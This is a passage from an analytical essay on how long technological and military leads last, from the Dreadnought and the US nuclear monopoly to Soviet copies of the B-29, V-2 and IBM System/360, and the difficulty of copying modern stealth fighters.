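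Bostrom's figures match the table above wherever the two overlap, but his one-month gap in human spaceflight understates the American lag. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight that May did not reach orbit, and no American orbited the Earth until February 1962, ten months after Gagarin. Some of Bostrom's dates for later holders are also doubtful. He lists China as having a deployed ICBM in 1971, but China first flew the missile that year and deployed it about ten years later. He gives Britain MIRVs from 1979, but British submarines did not carry them until 1994. Neither date affects the gaps between the superpowers, and Bostrom warns that such gaps are somewhat arbitrary because they depend on what counts as an equivalent capability.

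The shortest gaps do not measure copying, because the follower was already close to finishing when the leader succeeded. The United States had announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite, and both it and the Soviet Union were developing ICBMs years before either had one that worked. Followers took three to five years to match the dreadnought, the fission bomb and MIRVs, and they did most of their work after they knew what the leader was building. Those cases are a better guide to how long a lead lasts when a rival has to react to it.

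### The Dreadnought race

HMS Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns, when most battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. Britain built it in 14 months. Germany paused construction to redesign its ships and did not begin the Nassau, its first dreadnought, until July 1907. The Nassau had smaller 11-inch guns and old-fashioned piston engines. The new ships were also too big for the Kiel Canal, which linked Germany's two coasts, and engineers did not finish widening it until 1914.

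The Dreadnought made older battleships much less valuable, and Britain had more of them than any other country. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that this helped newer naval powers such as Germany gain on Britain after initially falling behind, because they had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon. Some British critics made the same argument at the time.

Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed the ship through, could answer that Britain's old fleet was about to lose its value anyway. The American Congress had authorised two battleships armed entirely with big guns in March 1905, seven months before work on the Dreadnought began, and that May Japan had started building a ship designed on the same principle. If Britain had waited, it would have lost the value of its old ships without gaining a head start. This seems the stronger argument, although Britain probably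 brought the change forward by a few years by building so fast.

Germany matched the type of ship in under three years, but it never had as many as Britain, which stayed ahead after 1909 by building more. Fear of German construction led Britain to order eight in a single year, and when war broke out in 1914 it had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers (faster ships with thinner armour) to Germany's 18.

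### Money and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some military innovations spread widely and others hardly at all. The theory covers major changes in how armed forces fight, so adopting an innovation means learning to use the equipment as well as acquiring it. Horowitz measures the spread from the "demonstration point", when a first user shows the world what the innovation can do, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima.

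How far and how fast the innovation then spreads depends on how much money it takes, mainly the price of each unit, and on how much a force has to reorganise. The price is less of an obstacle if the technology also has civilian uses, since commercial demand pays for part of its development. Horowitz expects a force to reorganise more easily if it defines its purpose broadly, spends a lot on experiments and is relatively young, which he measures by the time since the country last changed its regime or lost a major war.

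A *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies sets out how Horowitz rates his four main cases:

| Innovation | Money needed | Reorganisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low |
| Battleships | Medium | Medium |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High |

Expensive innovations should favour countries that are already powerful, while cheap ones should threaten them. Innovations that require a lot of reorganisation should give the first user a longer lead.

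Aircraft carriers fit the theory well. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) recounts that the Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but valued it mainly for launching aircraft that spotted targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield that attacked ships by itself. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy this way of fighting and failed. Operating a carrier means launching and landing aircraft on a moving ship while coordinating with the rest of the fleet, and a navy can learn this only by practising.

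In 2018 Horowitz judged that China, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent at operating aircraft carriers. It has since progressed considerably, and in November 2025 it commissioned its third carrier, the Fujian. The ship launches aircraft with electromagnetic catapults, which previously only the newest American carrier had. Even so, China commissioned it more than 80 years after the carrier battles of the Second World War.

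The number of navies that have mastered carriers depends on the standard used. According to a criticism in the Yale review, Horowitz seems to count only navies with a very large carrier and a full group of escorts, which leaves out France and its Charles de Gaulle. A lower standard would add other navies to the list, but not the Soviet Union's.

The Soviet Union, the strongest rival, had decades to match American carriers and could not, which makes it an important exception to the short lags in the table. It relied instead on submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten them. Horowitz found that far more countries have countered carriers in this way than have built their own. A follower can therefore reduce the value of a lead without closing it.

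Nuclear weapons fit the theory less neatly. They were expensive. All five major powers of the Second World War had some kind of atomic programme, but only the United States committed fully, and at its peak its programme employed a thousandth of the American population, by Ord's figures. A country that got the bomb could use it without reorganising its whole army. The theory therefore predicts that rich countries would get nuclear weapons fairly quickly and poor ones would not.

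North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, while Germany and Japan have never built one. Horowitz answers the first objection by arguing that the bomb became cheaper as knowledge spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience, and that a poor country can spread its spending over many years. He answers the second by arguing that many rich countries relied on American protection instead. This implies that what a government wants matters as much as what it can afford, and his theory is not meant to explain what governments want. The Yale review gives the example of South Korea, which dropped its nuclear programme once it could count on American protection.

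The theory's other weakness is that an armed force's ability to reorganise is hard to measure well. As with Abramovitz's social capability, the best evidence that a navy had this ability may be that it mastered carriers. In an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Andrea and Mauro Gilli objected that Horowitz measured terrorist groups' flexibility by their age, when the management research he relied on suggests that size would be a better measure.

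His basic point holds despite these criticisms, because militaries with access to the same equipment have often achieved very different results. In the mid-nineteenth century, all of Europe's armies got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Prussia's was the first to combine them to move and direct large forces quickly, and the others then reorganised to do the same. Reluctance to change can also hold back the leader. Horowitz notes that the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, has been relatively hesitant to invest in drones.

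### The strongest rival and everyone else

In the races between the superpowers, the second country was never more than about five years behind the first, but the third was often much later. France launched a satellite eight years after the Soviet Union, and China put a person in orbit 42 years after Gagarin's flight. No fourth country has yet put a person in orbit with its own rocket. Eight decades after Hiroshima, only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

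A country can buy a weapon it cannot make. Brazil had a dreadnought in service in January 1910, about three months after Germany, because a British shipyard built it. Britain bought its first armed drones from the United States. Such purchases depend on the leading country's consent and do not teach the buyer to produce the next version, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a rival could catch up. Stealth aircraft and jet engines have been harder to match than most of the weapons in the table.

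### What the United States did with its nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years. If a lead of that length could ever let its holder dominate the world, the atomic bomb seems the likeliest weapon to have made it possible. But the American arsenal was tiny for most of the period. The Department of Energy has published official figures, and Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives a higher series:

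| Year | Bombs in stockpile, Department of Energy | Bombs built that year, Department of Energy | Bombs in stockpile, Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 235 |

About a month after Hiroshima, the US Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466. By the official count, the stockpile did not reach that minimum until 1949, the year the US monopoly ended. Many of the bombs were also not ready to use. In early 1947 the United States probably had enough parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together.

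Delivering the bombs was just as difficult. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes the first delivery system as a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb. In 1948 the air force had only about 30 B-29s adapted to carry atomic bombs, all in one unit in New Mexico. They could not reach most Soviet targets and return without bases abroad, and would have had to fly past Soviet fighters. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the bomber force, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew completed the mission as planned.

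American leaders considered how to use their advantage. In June 1946 they proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all the world's atomic resources under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected its terms for inspection and enforcement. According to Ord, the United States and Britain had also gained control of about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war, but lower-grade ore was too common for this to stop the Soviet Union for long.

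Some people wanted the United States to go further. Bostrom notes that for a few years the philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have favoured threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear war to make it accept the Baruch Plan. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union at once, though he may have said so only to impress anti-communists in the military.

American military planners prepared for a war that the Soviet Union would start. By the end of 1948 they planned to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, more bombs than the official stockpile then contained. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that this attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee also concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously slow its army's advance into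 Western Europe.

The United States gained less influence from its atomic monopoly than one might expect. The bombs helped to end the war with Japan, although historians dispute how much they contributed compared with the Soviet declaration of war. They did not prevent communist governments from taking power across Eastern Europe. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the United States sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but these aircraft had not been adapted to carry atomic bombs, and the blockade lasted another ten months. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but this is hard to judge because there is little evidence that Stalin planned one.

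### Would more bombs or more will have been enough?

The small arsenal was partly a choice. In August 1945 army officers expected to get about three new bombs a month. At that rate the United States would have had more than 80 by the end of 1947, but it had 13. Many scientists went home after the war, and the government did not treat production as urgent. Production grew much faster in 1948 and 1949, once the government made it a priority. The delay was also partly technical. The reactors that made plutonium were deteriorating, and in 1946 operators shut down the oldest to preserve it.

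In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book hosted by Katja Grace (2014), one participant argued that a sufficiently ruthless United States government could have dominated the world with even a small nuclear arsenal, by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was still off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after Germany took or destroyed much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it and might have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe.

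The Harmon committee's doubt that even 133 bombs would force a surrender supports the reply. An attack with more limited aims might have had a better chance, since the United States could keep its monopoly by destroying the Soviet reactors and laboratories without conquering the country. But American intelligence knew little about where these were, and most forecasts put the first Soviet bomb in the 1950s or later. The government did not know how soon its monopoly would end, so it had less reason to risk an attack.

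A government might also refuse a gamble that could succeed. A third participant in the discussion thought that the United States would probably not have accepted a 50% chance of world supremacy and a 50% chance of destruction, but that a less cautious leader might have. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.6 million in 1947. Bombing could not have replaced the troops needed to occupy the Soviet Union.

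The United States did not have enough bombs to devastate the Soviet Union until after its monopoly had ended. The years that followed are a partial test of whether more bombs would have changed American policy. By 1952 the United States had 841 bombs, according to the Department of Energy, and many more aircraft to carry them. The Soviet Union had perhaps 50 bombs and few ways of reaching American cities. Yet the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or use nuclear weapons in Korea, where it was fighting Chinese troops. The test is only partial because Soviet bombers could by then have struck America's allies in return.

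## What did the Soviet Union gain and lose by copying Western technology?

Most of the Soviet bombers that could have struck America's allies in the early 1950s were Tu-4s, copies of the American B-29. The Soviet Union also copied a German missile, a British jet engine, an American missile and a family of American computers. In aircraft and missiles it soon built successors that were as good as Western ones, and sometimes better. In computers it was still years behind when it collapsed in 1991.

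The table shows how long each copy took, counting from the decision to make it, and how far it trailed the original.

| Original | Soviet copy | Dates compared | Time to copy | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bomber (US) | Tu-4 | First flights, 1942 and 1947 | 23 months | 4 years 8 months |
| V-2 missile (Germany) | R-1 | First successful flights, 1942 and 1948 | 29 months | 6 years |
| Nene jet engine (Britain) | RD-45 | First run, 1944, and Soviet production, 1948 | About 2 years | About 4 years |
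| Sidewinder missile (US) | K-13 | Entry into service, 1956 and about 1960 | About 2 years | About 4 years |
| IBM System/360 computers (US) | ES EVM, or Ryad | First deliveries, 1965 and 1972–73 | About 5 years | 7–8 years |

### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 three American B-29s landed near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. It had no comparable bomber. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*, Andrei Tupolev's long-range bomber was behind schedule and lacked adequate equipment for navigating or aiming bombs. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Tupolev to copy the B-29 instead.

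Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, flew another, and kept the third whole for reference. CBS News reports that they measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 detailed drawings. About 900 factories and research institutes took part, and people worked 12 to 14 hours a day, partly because they feared exile to Siberia.

Soviet engineers could not copy the B-29 exactly because American sheet metal came in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills rolled it in millimetres. Always using the next thicker metric sheet would have made the bomber too heavy, and always using the next thinner one would have made it too weak, so they had to recalculate the structure part by part. Officials also accepted smaller safety margins. The prototype weighed about 340 kg more than a B-29, a difference of less than 1%.

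The engineers gave the Tu-4 Soviet cannon and a Soviet engine instead of copying the B-29's. The engine, the ASh-73, was descended from an American one that the Soviet Union had built under licence in the 1930s. Soviet engine makers were already good enough that copying the B-29's engine would have gained them little.

The first Tu-4 flew in May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. Boeing had taken 25 months from the order for its prototypes to the first flight, so copying saved only two months, much less than it saved the average firm in Mansfield's study. But Boeing could buy most of what it needed from existing suppliers, while Soviet factories had to learn to make pressurised cabins, remote-controlled gun turrets, radar, and new alloys and plastics. These skills were probably worth more than the bomber, because later Soviet aircraft needed them too.

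The Tu-4 soon became obsolete. It entered service in 1949 and could reach most of the United States only on a one-way flight. In October 1951 Soviet-built MiG-15 jet fighters shot down so many B-29s over Korea that the US Air Force stopped sending them out by day. A Tu-4 would have been just as vulnerable to American jets. Soviet factories stopped making it in 1952, after building 847.

By then Tupolev had designed replacements of his own. The Tu-16 jet bomber first flew in April 1952, more than four years after its nearest American equivalent, the B-47. The intercontinental Tu-95 flew that November, only seven months after the B-52, although its propellers made it slower.

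### From the V-2 to the R-7

American troops reached the main V-2 factory, near Nordhausen in central Germany, before the Soviet army did. They took enough parts for about 100 missiles, and most of the leading German engineers went to the Americans. Soviet engineers, including Sergei Korolev, spent more than a year in Germany collecting the remaining parts and reconstructing drawings with the help of Germans who had stayed. In October 1946 Soviet troops put more than 2,000 German specialists from various industries on trains to the Soviet Union. Perhaps 150 of them were rocket engineers.

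In late 1947 the Soviet Union test-fired V-2s assembled from captured parts. German specialists traced a guidance fault that had sent one of them far off course. Korolev wanted to go straight to a better missile, but the government insisted on first making the R-1, an exact copy of the V-2 built from Soviet materials. Boris Chertok, one of Korolev's engineers, recalled in his memoirs that this was hard because Soviet industry could supply equivalents for only 32 of the V-2's 86 kinds of steel and 21 of its 59 non-ferrous metals.

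The R-1 first flew successfully in October 1948. The same engineers then went far beyond it:

| Missile | First flew | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R-1 | 1948 | 270 km |
| R-2 | 1949 | 600 km |
| R-5 | 1953 | 1,200 km |
| R-7 | 1957 | 8,000 km |

The R-2 was still a stretched V-2 with a warhead that separated in flight. The R-7 had almost nothing in common with the V-2. It had four boosters around a central stage, and all five burned kerosene instead of the V-2's alcohol. In 1957 the R-7 made the first intercontinental missile flight and launched the first satellite.

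The captured Germans contributed little to this later progress. They worked on an island in a lake northwest of Moscow, where they produced designs that the Soviet Union never built. Nearly all had gone home by the end of 1953. They were most useful in the first two years, when Soviet engineers were still learning how the V-2 worked.

The Soviet missile lead in 1957 also resulted partly from American choices. The United States had more of the V-2's designers, but it cancelled its first intercontinental missile project in 1947 and did not give another one top priority until 1954. It preferred bombers, which could reach the Soviet Union from bases in allied countries. The Soviet Union had no such bases near the United States, so it had more reason to develop missiles quickly.

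### A British engine and an American missile

After the war, Soviet designers had good jet airframes but no engine powerful enough for them. They knew of Rolls-Royce's Nene, one of the most powerful jet engines in the world. Stalin reportedly doubted that anyone would be foolish enough to sell such engines, but in 1946 the British government agreed to sell the Soviet Union several dozen Nenes and smaller Derwents. Ministers wanted the trade and believed newer designs would soon replace these engines.

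The MiG-15, powered by a Nene engine, first flew in December 1947, three months after its American rival, the F-86. Both had swept-back wings, which drew on captured German research. Soviet factories began making a copy of the Nene, the RD-45, in 1948. Their main difficulty was the heat-resistant alloy for the turbine blades, because chemical analysis of a finished engine could show the metal's composition but not how the maker had treated it. Vladimir Klimov's engineers then enlarged the engine to produce about a fifth more thrust. With this version, the VK-1, the MiG-15 could climb faster than most F-86s over Korea.

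The British ministers were right that the Nene's basic design had little future. Western companies were already moving to a slimmer type of jet engine, and the Soviet Union had to develop its own. But buying the Nene gave it a first-class fighter when it needed one.

The American Sidewinder air-to-air missile steered towards the heat of an enemy's engine. In September 1958 Taiwanese pilots fired several at Chinese fighters, and one lodged in a MiG-17 without exploding. The pilot landed with it, and China eventually passed the missile to the Soviet Union. The Soviet copy, the K-13, was in service about two years later.

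The Sidewinder was unusually easy to copy because it was designed to be simple, with only about two dozen moving parts. Gennady Sokolovsky, a Soviet missile engineer, later compared studying it to a university course in missile design. As with the V-2, Soviet engineers eventually improved on the original. The R-73, which entered service in the mid-1980s, could turn more sharply than any Sidewinder of its time and hit targets far to the side of the aircraft that fired it. The United States did not have a comparable missile in service until 2003.

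### Why the Soviet Union chose IBM

The Soviet Union began only about two years behind in computers. Its first modern computer, the MESM, was working in 1951, and the first comparable British machine had started in 1949. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, traces how the gap then widened. Soviet leaders thought of computers mainly as calculators for scientists and engineers. The country also had nothing like the American companies that already sold typewriters and adding machines to offices and knew what those customers needed.

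The first large American computer built from transistors went on sale in 1958. The main Soviet scientific computer, the M-20, did not get a transistor version until late 1964. The Soviet Union made perhaps 3,000 of the two models in about 15 years, while IBM made more than 14,000 of its 1400 series in four years.

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. A customer that outgrew a small model could buy a larger one without rewriting its software. IBM had built more than 35,000 by 1970. The Soviet Union started its own family, the Ural-10 series, at almost the same time, but its machines were hard to program and poorly suited to office work. Goodman doubts that factories made more than 1,000 of them.

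By 1967 the Soviet government had acknowledged that its efforts to catch up in computing had failed. *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026) uses newly declassified archives to reconstruct the government's three options: concentrate its resources on Soviet designs, buy the best foreign computers and copy them, or buy licences that came with documents, equipment and software. Officials thought licences would be quickest and cheapest, but Western export controls gave them little chance of getting one from IBM.

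A decree of 30 December 1967 ordered a large expansion of computer production. Bodrova and colleagues found that it provided for new factories and research institutes and did not plan to end Soviet production, though many historians have blamed it for ending original Soviet work. The argument over which design to follow continued for another two years. The project became the Unified System, or ES EVM, and its computers were also called Ryad, Russian for "series". Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project.

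The best argument for IBM's design was that a compatible Soviet computer could in principle run software written for System/360. IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of working years on those programs. East Germany was already copying IBM and pressed the other countries to do the same. Thousands of offices had also used IBM's design successfully, which was not true of the Ural-10.

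Several leading Soviet computer scientists opposed copying IBM's System/360. Kuzminskiy (2023) describes a proposal to follow the British company ICL instead, which was made to a state commission in August and September 1969. ICL, unlike IBM, was willing to help. The commission's chairman, Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, spoke against copying IBM later that year. Opponents pointed out that System/360 was already several years old and would be much older by the time a copy was ready. They also feared losing design teams that had produced good computers, above all the BESM-6, which could perform about a million operations a second in the late 1960s.

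Kuzminskiy notes that the ES computers were not primarily for scientific work, and that the fastest of the first generation, made in 1978, performed only 700,000 operations per second. The BESM-6 was a weaker alternative than its speed suggests. Factories made little more than 150 of them between 1965 and 1977, and the machine's small memory and unreliable printers and tape drives kept it from running at full capacity.

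Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) conclude in *How IBM Won* that the Soviet authorities ignored the scientists' alternatives to copying IBM's System/360, partly because each ministry put its own interests first. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra later called the decision to copy it the greatest American victory of the Cold War.

### How far behind the copies were

Soviet engineers copied the instruction set of IBM's computers and the way the main units fitted together, but built the machines from their own components. Tupolev's engineers, by contrast, had copied the B-29 part by part. East Germany came closest to copying IBM's hardware as well. Its engineers dismantled and measured an IBM computer, and the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimated that they spent at least 7,000 person-years developing their version, the ES-1040. It was the most reliable of the first-generation Ryad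 computers and could run IBM's programs unmodified.

The project soon fell behind. The 1971 plan called for 20 of the first model, but factories made five. Soviet officials had hinted that 12,000 to 15,000 ES computers would be available in 1971–75, but the CIA estimated that all the countries together made about 1,700. These had only about a quarter of the planned memory. Bodrova and colleagues report that an early model cost one and a half times as much as the older Soviet Minsk-32 but was less powerful.

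The first ES computers reached customers seven to eight years after the corresponding IBM models. The second generation, modelled on IBM's System/370, had about the same lag. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) gave the American lead for each kind of equipment, in most cases from the dates when comparable products first reached customers:

| Technology | American lead |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
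| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years |
| Mainframes (large office computers) | 7–8 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 years |

The agency thought the lead in mainframes would be about four years longer if it counted the quality and number of computers as well. It expected most of these leads to grow by one to three years by 1986.

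The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that the United States made 20 times as many computers as the Soviet Union in 1970. American intelligence had an incomplete view of Soviet industry, but the Soviet government's own figures show a gap at least as large. The Soviet archives give a ratio of 22 for 1968, and 65 when output is measured by computing power.

### Why copying worked for weapons but not for computers

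Bombers like the B-29 were improving slowly when Tupolev copied one. A month after the Tu-4's first flight, Boeing flew the B-50, which was only an improved B-29. Memory chips improved much faster, with the capacity of the best ones quadrupling roughly every three years. At that rate, even a perfect Soviet copy would have about a sixth of the capacity of the best current chips if it came out four years after the original.

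Chips were also harder to manufacture than to copy on paper. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) compared Soviet circuits with the Texas Instruments ones they imitated. The first Soviet circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones, but Soviet factories could not make the chips run fast enough. American manufacturers made theirs faster by adding gold to precisely chosen parts. Soviet factories apparently could not do this, so they added an extra transistor instead.

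Soviet factories also had low yields, meaning few of their chips worked properly, and the armed forces took the best of those. American companies raised their yields largely by making enormous numbers of chips, which helped them quickly find what was going wrong. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundred and a thousand times smaller, so Soviet factories had far fewer chances to learn.

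Published information could mislead engineers who had no contact with the people behind it. American journals praised circuit boards with many layers, and the Soviet designers of the ES-1050 used 12. American designers typically used no more than four for such circuits, because each extra layer meant more faulty boards. The CIA thought the Soviet designers might not have realised that American enthusiasm had faded.

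Even a complete factory supplied from abroad could produce far less than its capacity. A Japanese company built one in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, to make a type of computer memory from plated wire, and handed it over in December 1976. The plant had the capacity to produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than 8 million, about 4% of what it could have made in that time. The equipment worked, but according to the CIA, the Soviet metals used in it were of too low quality. The Japanese company itself stopped making this kind of memory in the year it delivered the factory.

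Software was easier to get than hardware, and the Soviet bloc obtained much of it legally. A novice could duplicate a program at once, while a team of engineers needed one to four years to reverse engineer a microprocessor. But Soviet circuits differed from IBM's, so adapting IBM's operating systems, which manage a computer's memory and equipment, took about as long as IBM had needed to write them. *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, a memoir published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, credits young graduates with making the adaptation possible. The CIA reported that such programmers found the work tedious. The commands stayed in English, so some operators needed dictionaries to run their computers.

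Customers had trouble using the computers they received. Six ES computers delivered to one ministry's organisations in 1972 stood idle because they came without software. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan kept its computer in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated, and used it for three hours a day instead of the expected 15. Goodman found that repairs taking hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union.

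Soviet factories had little reason to improve their products. Planners judged a computer plant mainly by how many processors it built, so the manager had no incentive to spend money on printers, spare parts or service. Introducing a new model meant finding new suppliers and retraining workers, and risked a penalty if output fell. If the plant greatly exceeded its target, planners might raise the next one. Customers could not go to a competitor. Some managers may not have wanted a computer at all, since accurate records could expose the unofficial deals that kept their factories supplied.

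A bomber or missile had one powerful customer that could reject bad work and order hundreds of factories to cooperate. The government could not watch thousands of computer users in the same way. On projects the government cared about, Soviet engineers often found ways around poor components. Soviet intercontinental missiles carried three computers to do the work of one, and by 1985 the CIA knew of no failed test blamed on the set as a whole. But engineers could not work around every problem, and the agency believed that a lack of fast computers had delayed or weakened projects such as missile defence.

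### Was copying the mistake?

Defenders of the decision to copy Western computers can argue that a poorer country had no better option, and that central planning and Western embargoes caused the lag. Most of the lag did develop before the copying began. Soviet computers went from about two years behind in 1951 to about six in the mid-1960s, while the country was building mainly its own designs. Both generations of ES mainframes, which were copies, lagged by seven or eight years, so copying may have stopped the gap from growing much further.

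Goodman points out that Japanese companies also copied IBM, and did so with the most success. Unlike Soviet producers, they had to compete with IBM for customers and could buy American components and equipment freely. Their success therefore shows that copying IBM could work, but it does not show whether planning or the embargo did more harm to the Soviet effort.

The embargo began in the late 1940s, soon after Britain sold the Nene. The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on lists of goods to withhold from communist countries. They allowed the sale of some smaller computers but blocked the most powerful ones. Time reported, for example, that the American government stopped the sale of a $13 million Cyber 76 in 1977, which the Soviet Union said it wanted for weather forecasting.

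Controls on manufacturing equipment probably mattered more than controls on computers. In 1971 the CIA said the equipment controls had so far denied the Soviet Union the technology to mass-produce integrated circuits, which was what the ES project lacked. The Soviet Union later got much of this equipment, often illegally, but smuggled machines came late and without the maker's help.

Companies evaded export controls in other fields too. From 1982 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine secretly supplied the Soviet Union with advanced milling machines for submarine propellers, with control systems from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

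Other evidence points to problems inside the Soviet Union. The Yerevan factory got its Japanese equipment and programmers got IBM's software despite the embargo, but both projects still went badly. Soviet rules also kept most specialists from travelling abroad or sharing their knowledge at home. East Germany faced the same embargo and had a planned economy too, yet it made a better computer. It had skilled engineers, close contacts with West German companies and a supply of Western components. Even so, East Germany was making only about 100 of them a year in 1975.

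Planning was also only part of the explanation, because planners could have given computers more money. Bodrova and colleagues found that the government cut funding sharply after 1967 as its priorities changed. Goodman thinks the Soviet armed forces could have had better computers in the early 1960s if they had pressed for them.

Soviet designs would probably have had the same weaknesses. The Elbrus computers, developed during the 1970s, borrowed ideas from an American company but were much more ambitious than its machines. The first version could have up to ten processors, but most of the machines delivered seem to have had only one, and slow disks limited what they could do. A Soviet scientist said in September 1983 that nobody had yet produced the second version, which would have been the country's first supercomputer. The United States had delivered one in 1976.

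Copying was therefore a reasonable way to start, but it had a drawback as a permanent policy. A follower that waits for the leader's finished product always trails by at least the time it takes to copy it. Soviet versions of American microprocessors appeared four to seven years after the originals. Korolev escaped this limit by designing his own missiles after copying the V-2, but the computer industry copied System/360 and then System/370.

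## Have modern weapons become harder to copy?

Soviet engineers copied the B-29 bomber and the Sidewinder missile in about two years each. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that no country could copy a leading weapon that quickly today. They think weapons have become so complex that imitation saves much less time and money than it did before the First World War.

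### Why complexity might protect the leader

The Gillis count hundreds of components in a combat aircraft of the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Any part can interfere with any other, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of parts. An aircraft with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs, and one with 300,000 parts has 45 billion. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

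The early part counts look too low. The B-29 already had about 105,000 parts in the 1940s, so the number may only have tripled since then. The growth in software is harder to dispute. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

Small flaws also cause bigger problems than they used to. A stealth aircraft's shape and coating send very little radar energy back to the enemy. Three screws sticking up by less than an eighth of an inch made the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, easier to detect. In a turbofan, the type of jet engine that modern fighters use, a tenth of a millimetre in the gap between a spinning part and its surroundings can matter.

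The Gillis argue that civilian industry can no longer supply this kind of precision. During the First World War the car maker Rolls-Royce produced an excellent aircraft engine within a year of starting. Makers of military engines now need machine tools more accurate than any commercial companies have. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan led the world in many high technologies and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter, developed from the American F-16, was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much.

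The knowledge is also spread over many more people. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so one engineer could take only a small part of it abroad. Even the original maker can lose the knowledge. The United States found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had left. Relearning the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

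### German battleships and Chinese stealth fighters

The Gillis compare Germany's answer to HMS Dreadnought with China's attempt to match the American F-22. When the Dreadnought appeared, Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships, and its navy had discouraged research on turbines. Germany still had its own dreadnoughts within three years and good turbines by 1910–11. Six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches from a British competitor. By the count the Gillis use, 2.3% of German shells and 2.45% of British shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

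The F-22 entered service in 2005 as the first "fifth-generation" fighter. It combines stealth, computers that merge data from many sensors, and supercruise, the ability to fly faster than sound without the afterburner, which uses a lot of fuel. China's equivalent, the J-20, entered service in 2017.

China had much more outside help than Germany did. Russia licensed it to build the Su-27 fighter, Israel shared expertise in radar and weapons, and China obtained wreckage of an F-117 that Serbia had shot down in 1999. Chinese hackers also broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of stealth fighters. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping hackers steal data on the F-22, the F-35 and the C-17 transport aircraft from Boeing and other American firms.

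In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli explained why stolen weapon designs are less useful than they sound. The designs may be out of date or contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider. They may also leave out how to make a material or how to get the parts working together.

In 2018 the J-20 still had serious weaknesses, according to the Gillis. Its sides and rear were too visible to radar, and so were its canards, the small wings near the nose. Its engines could not sustain supersonic flight without afterburners. Chinese media reported problems with its flight-control software, which is simpler than the software that merges sensor data.

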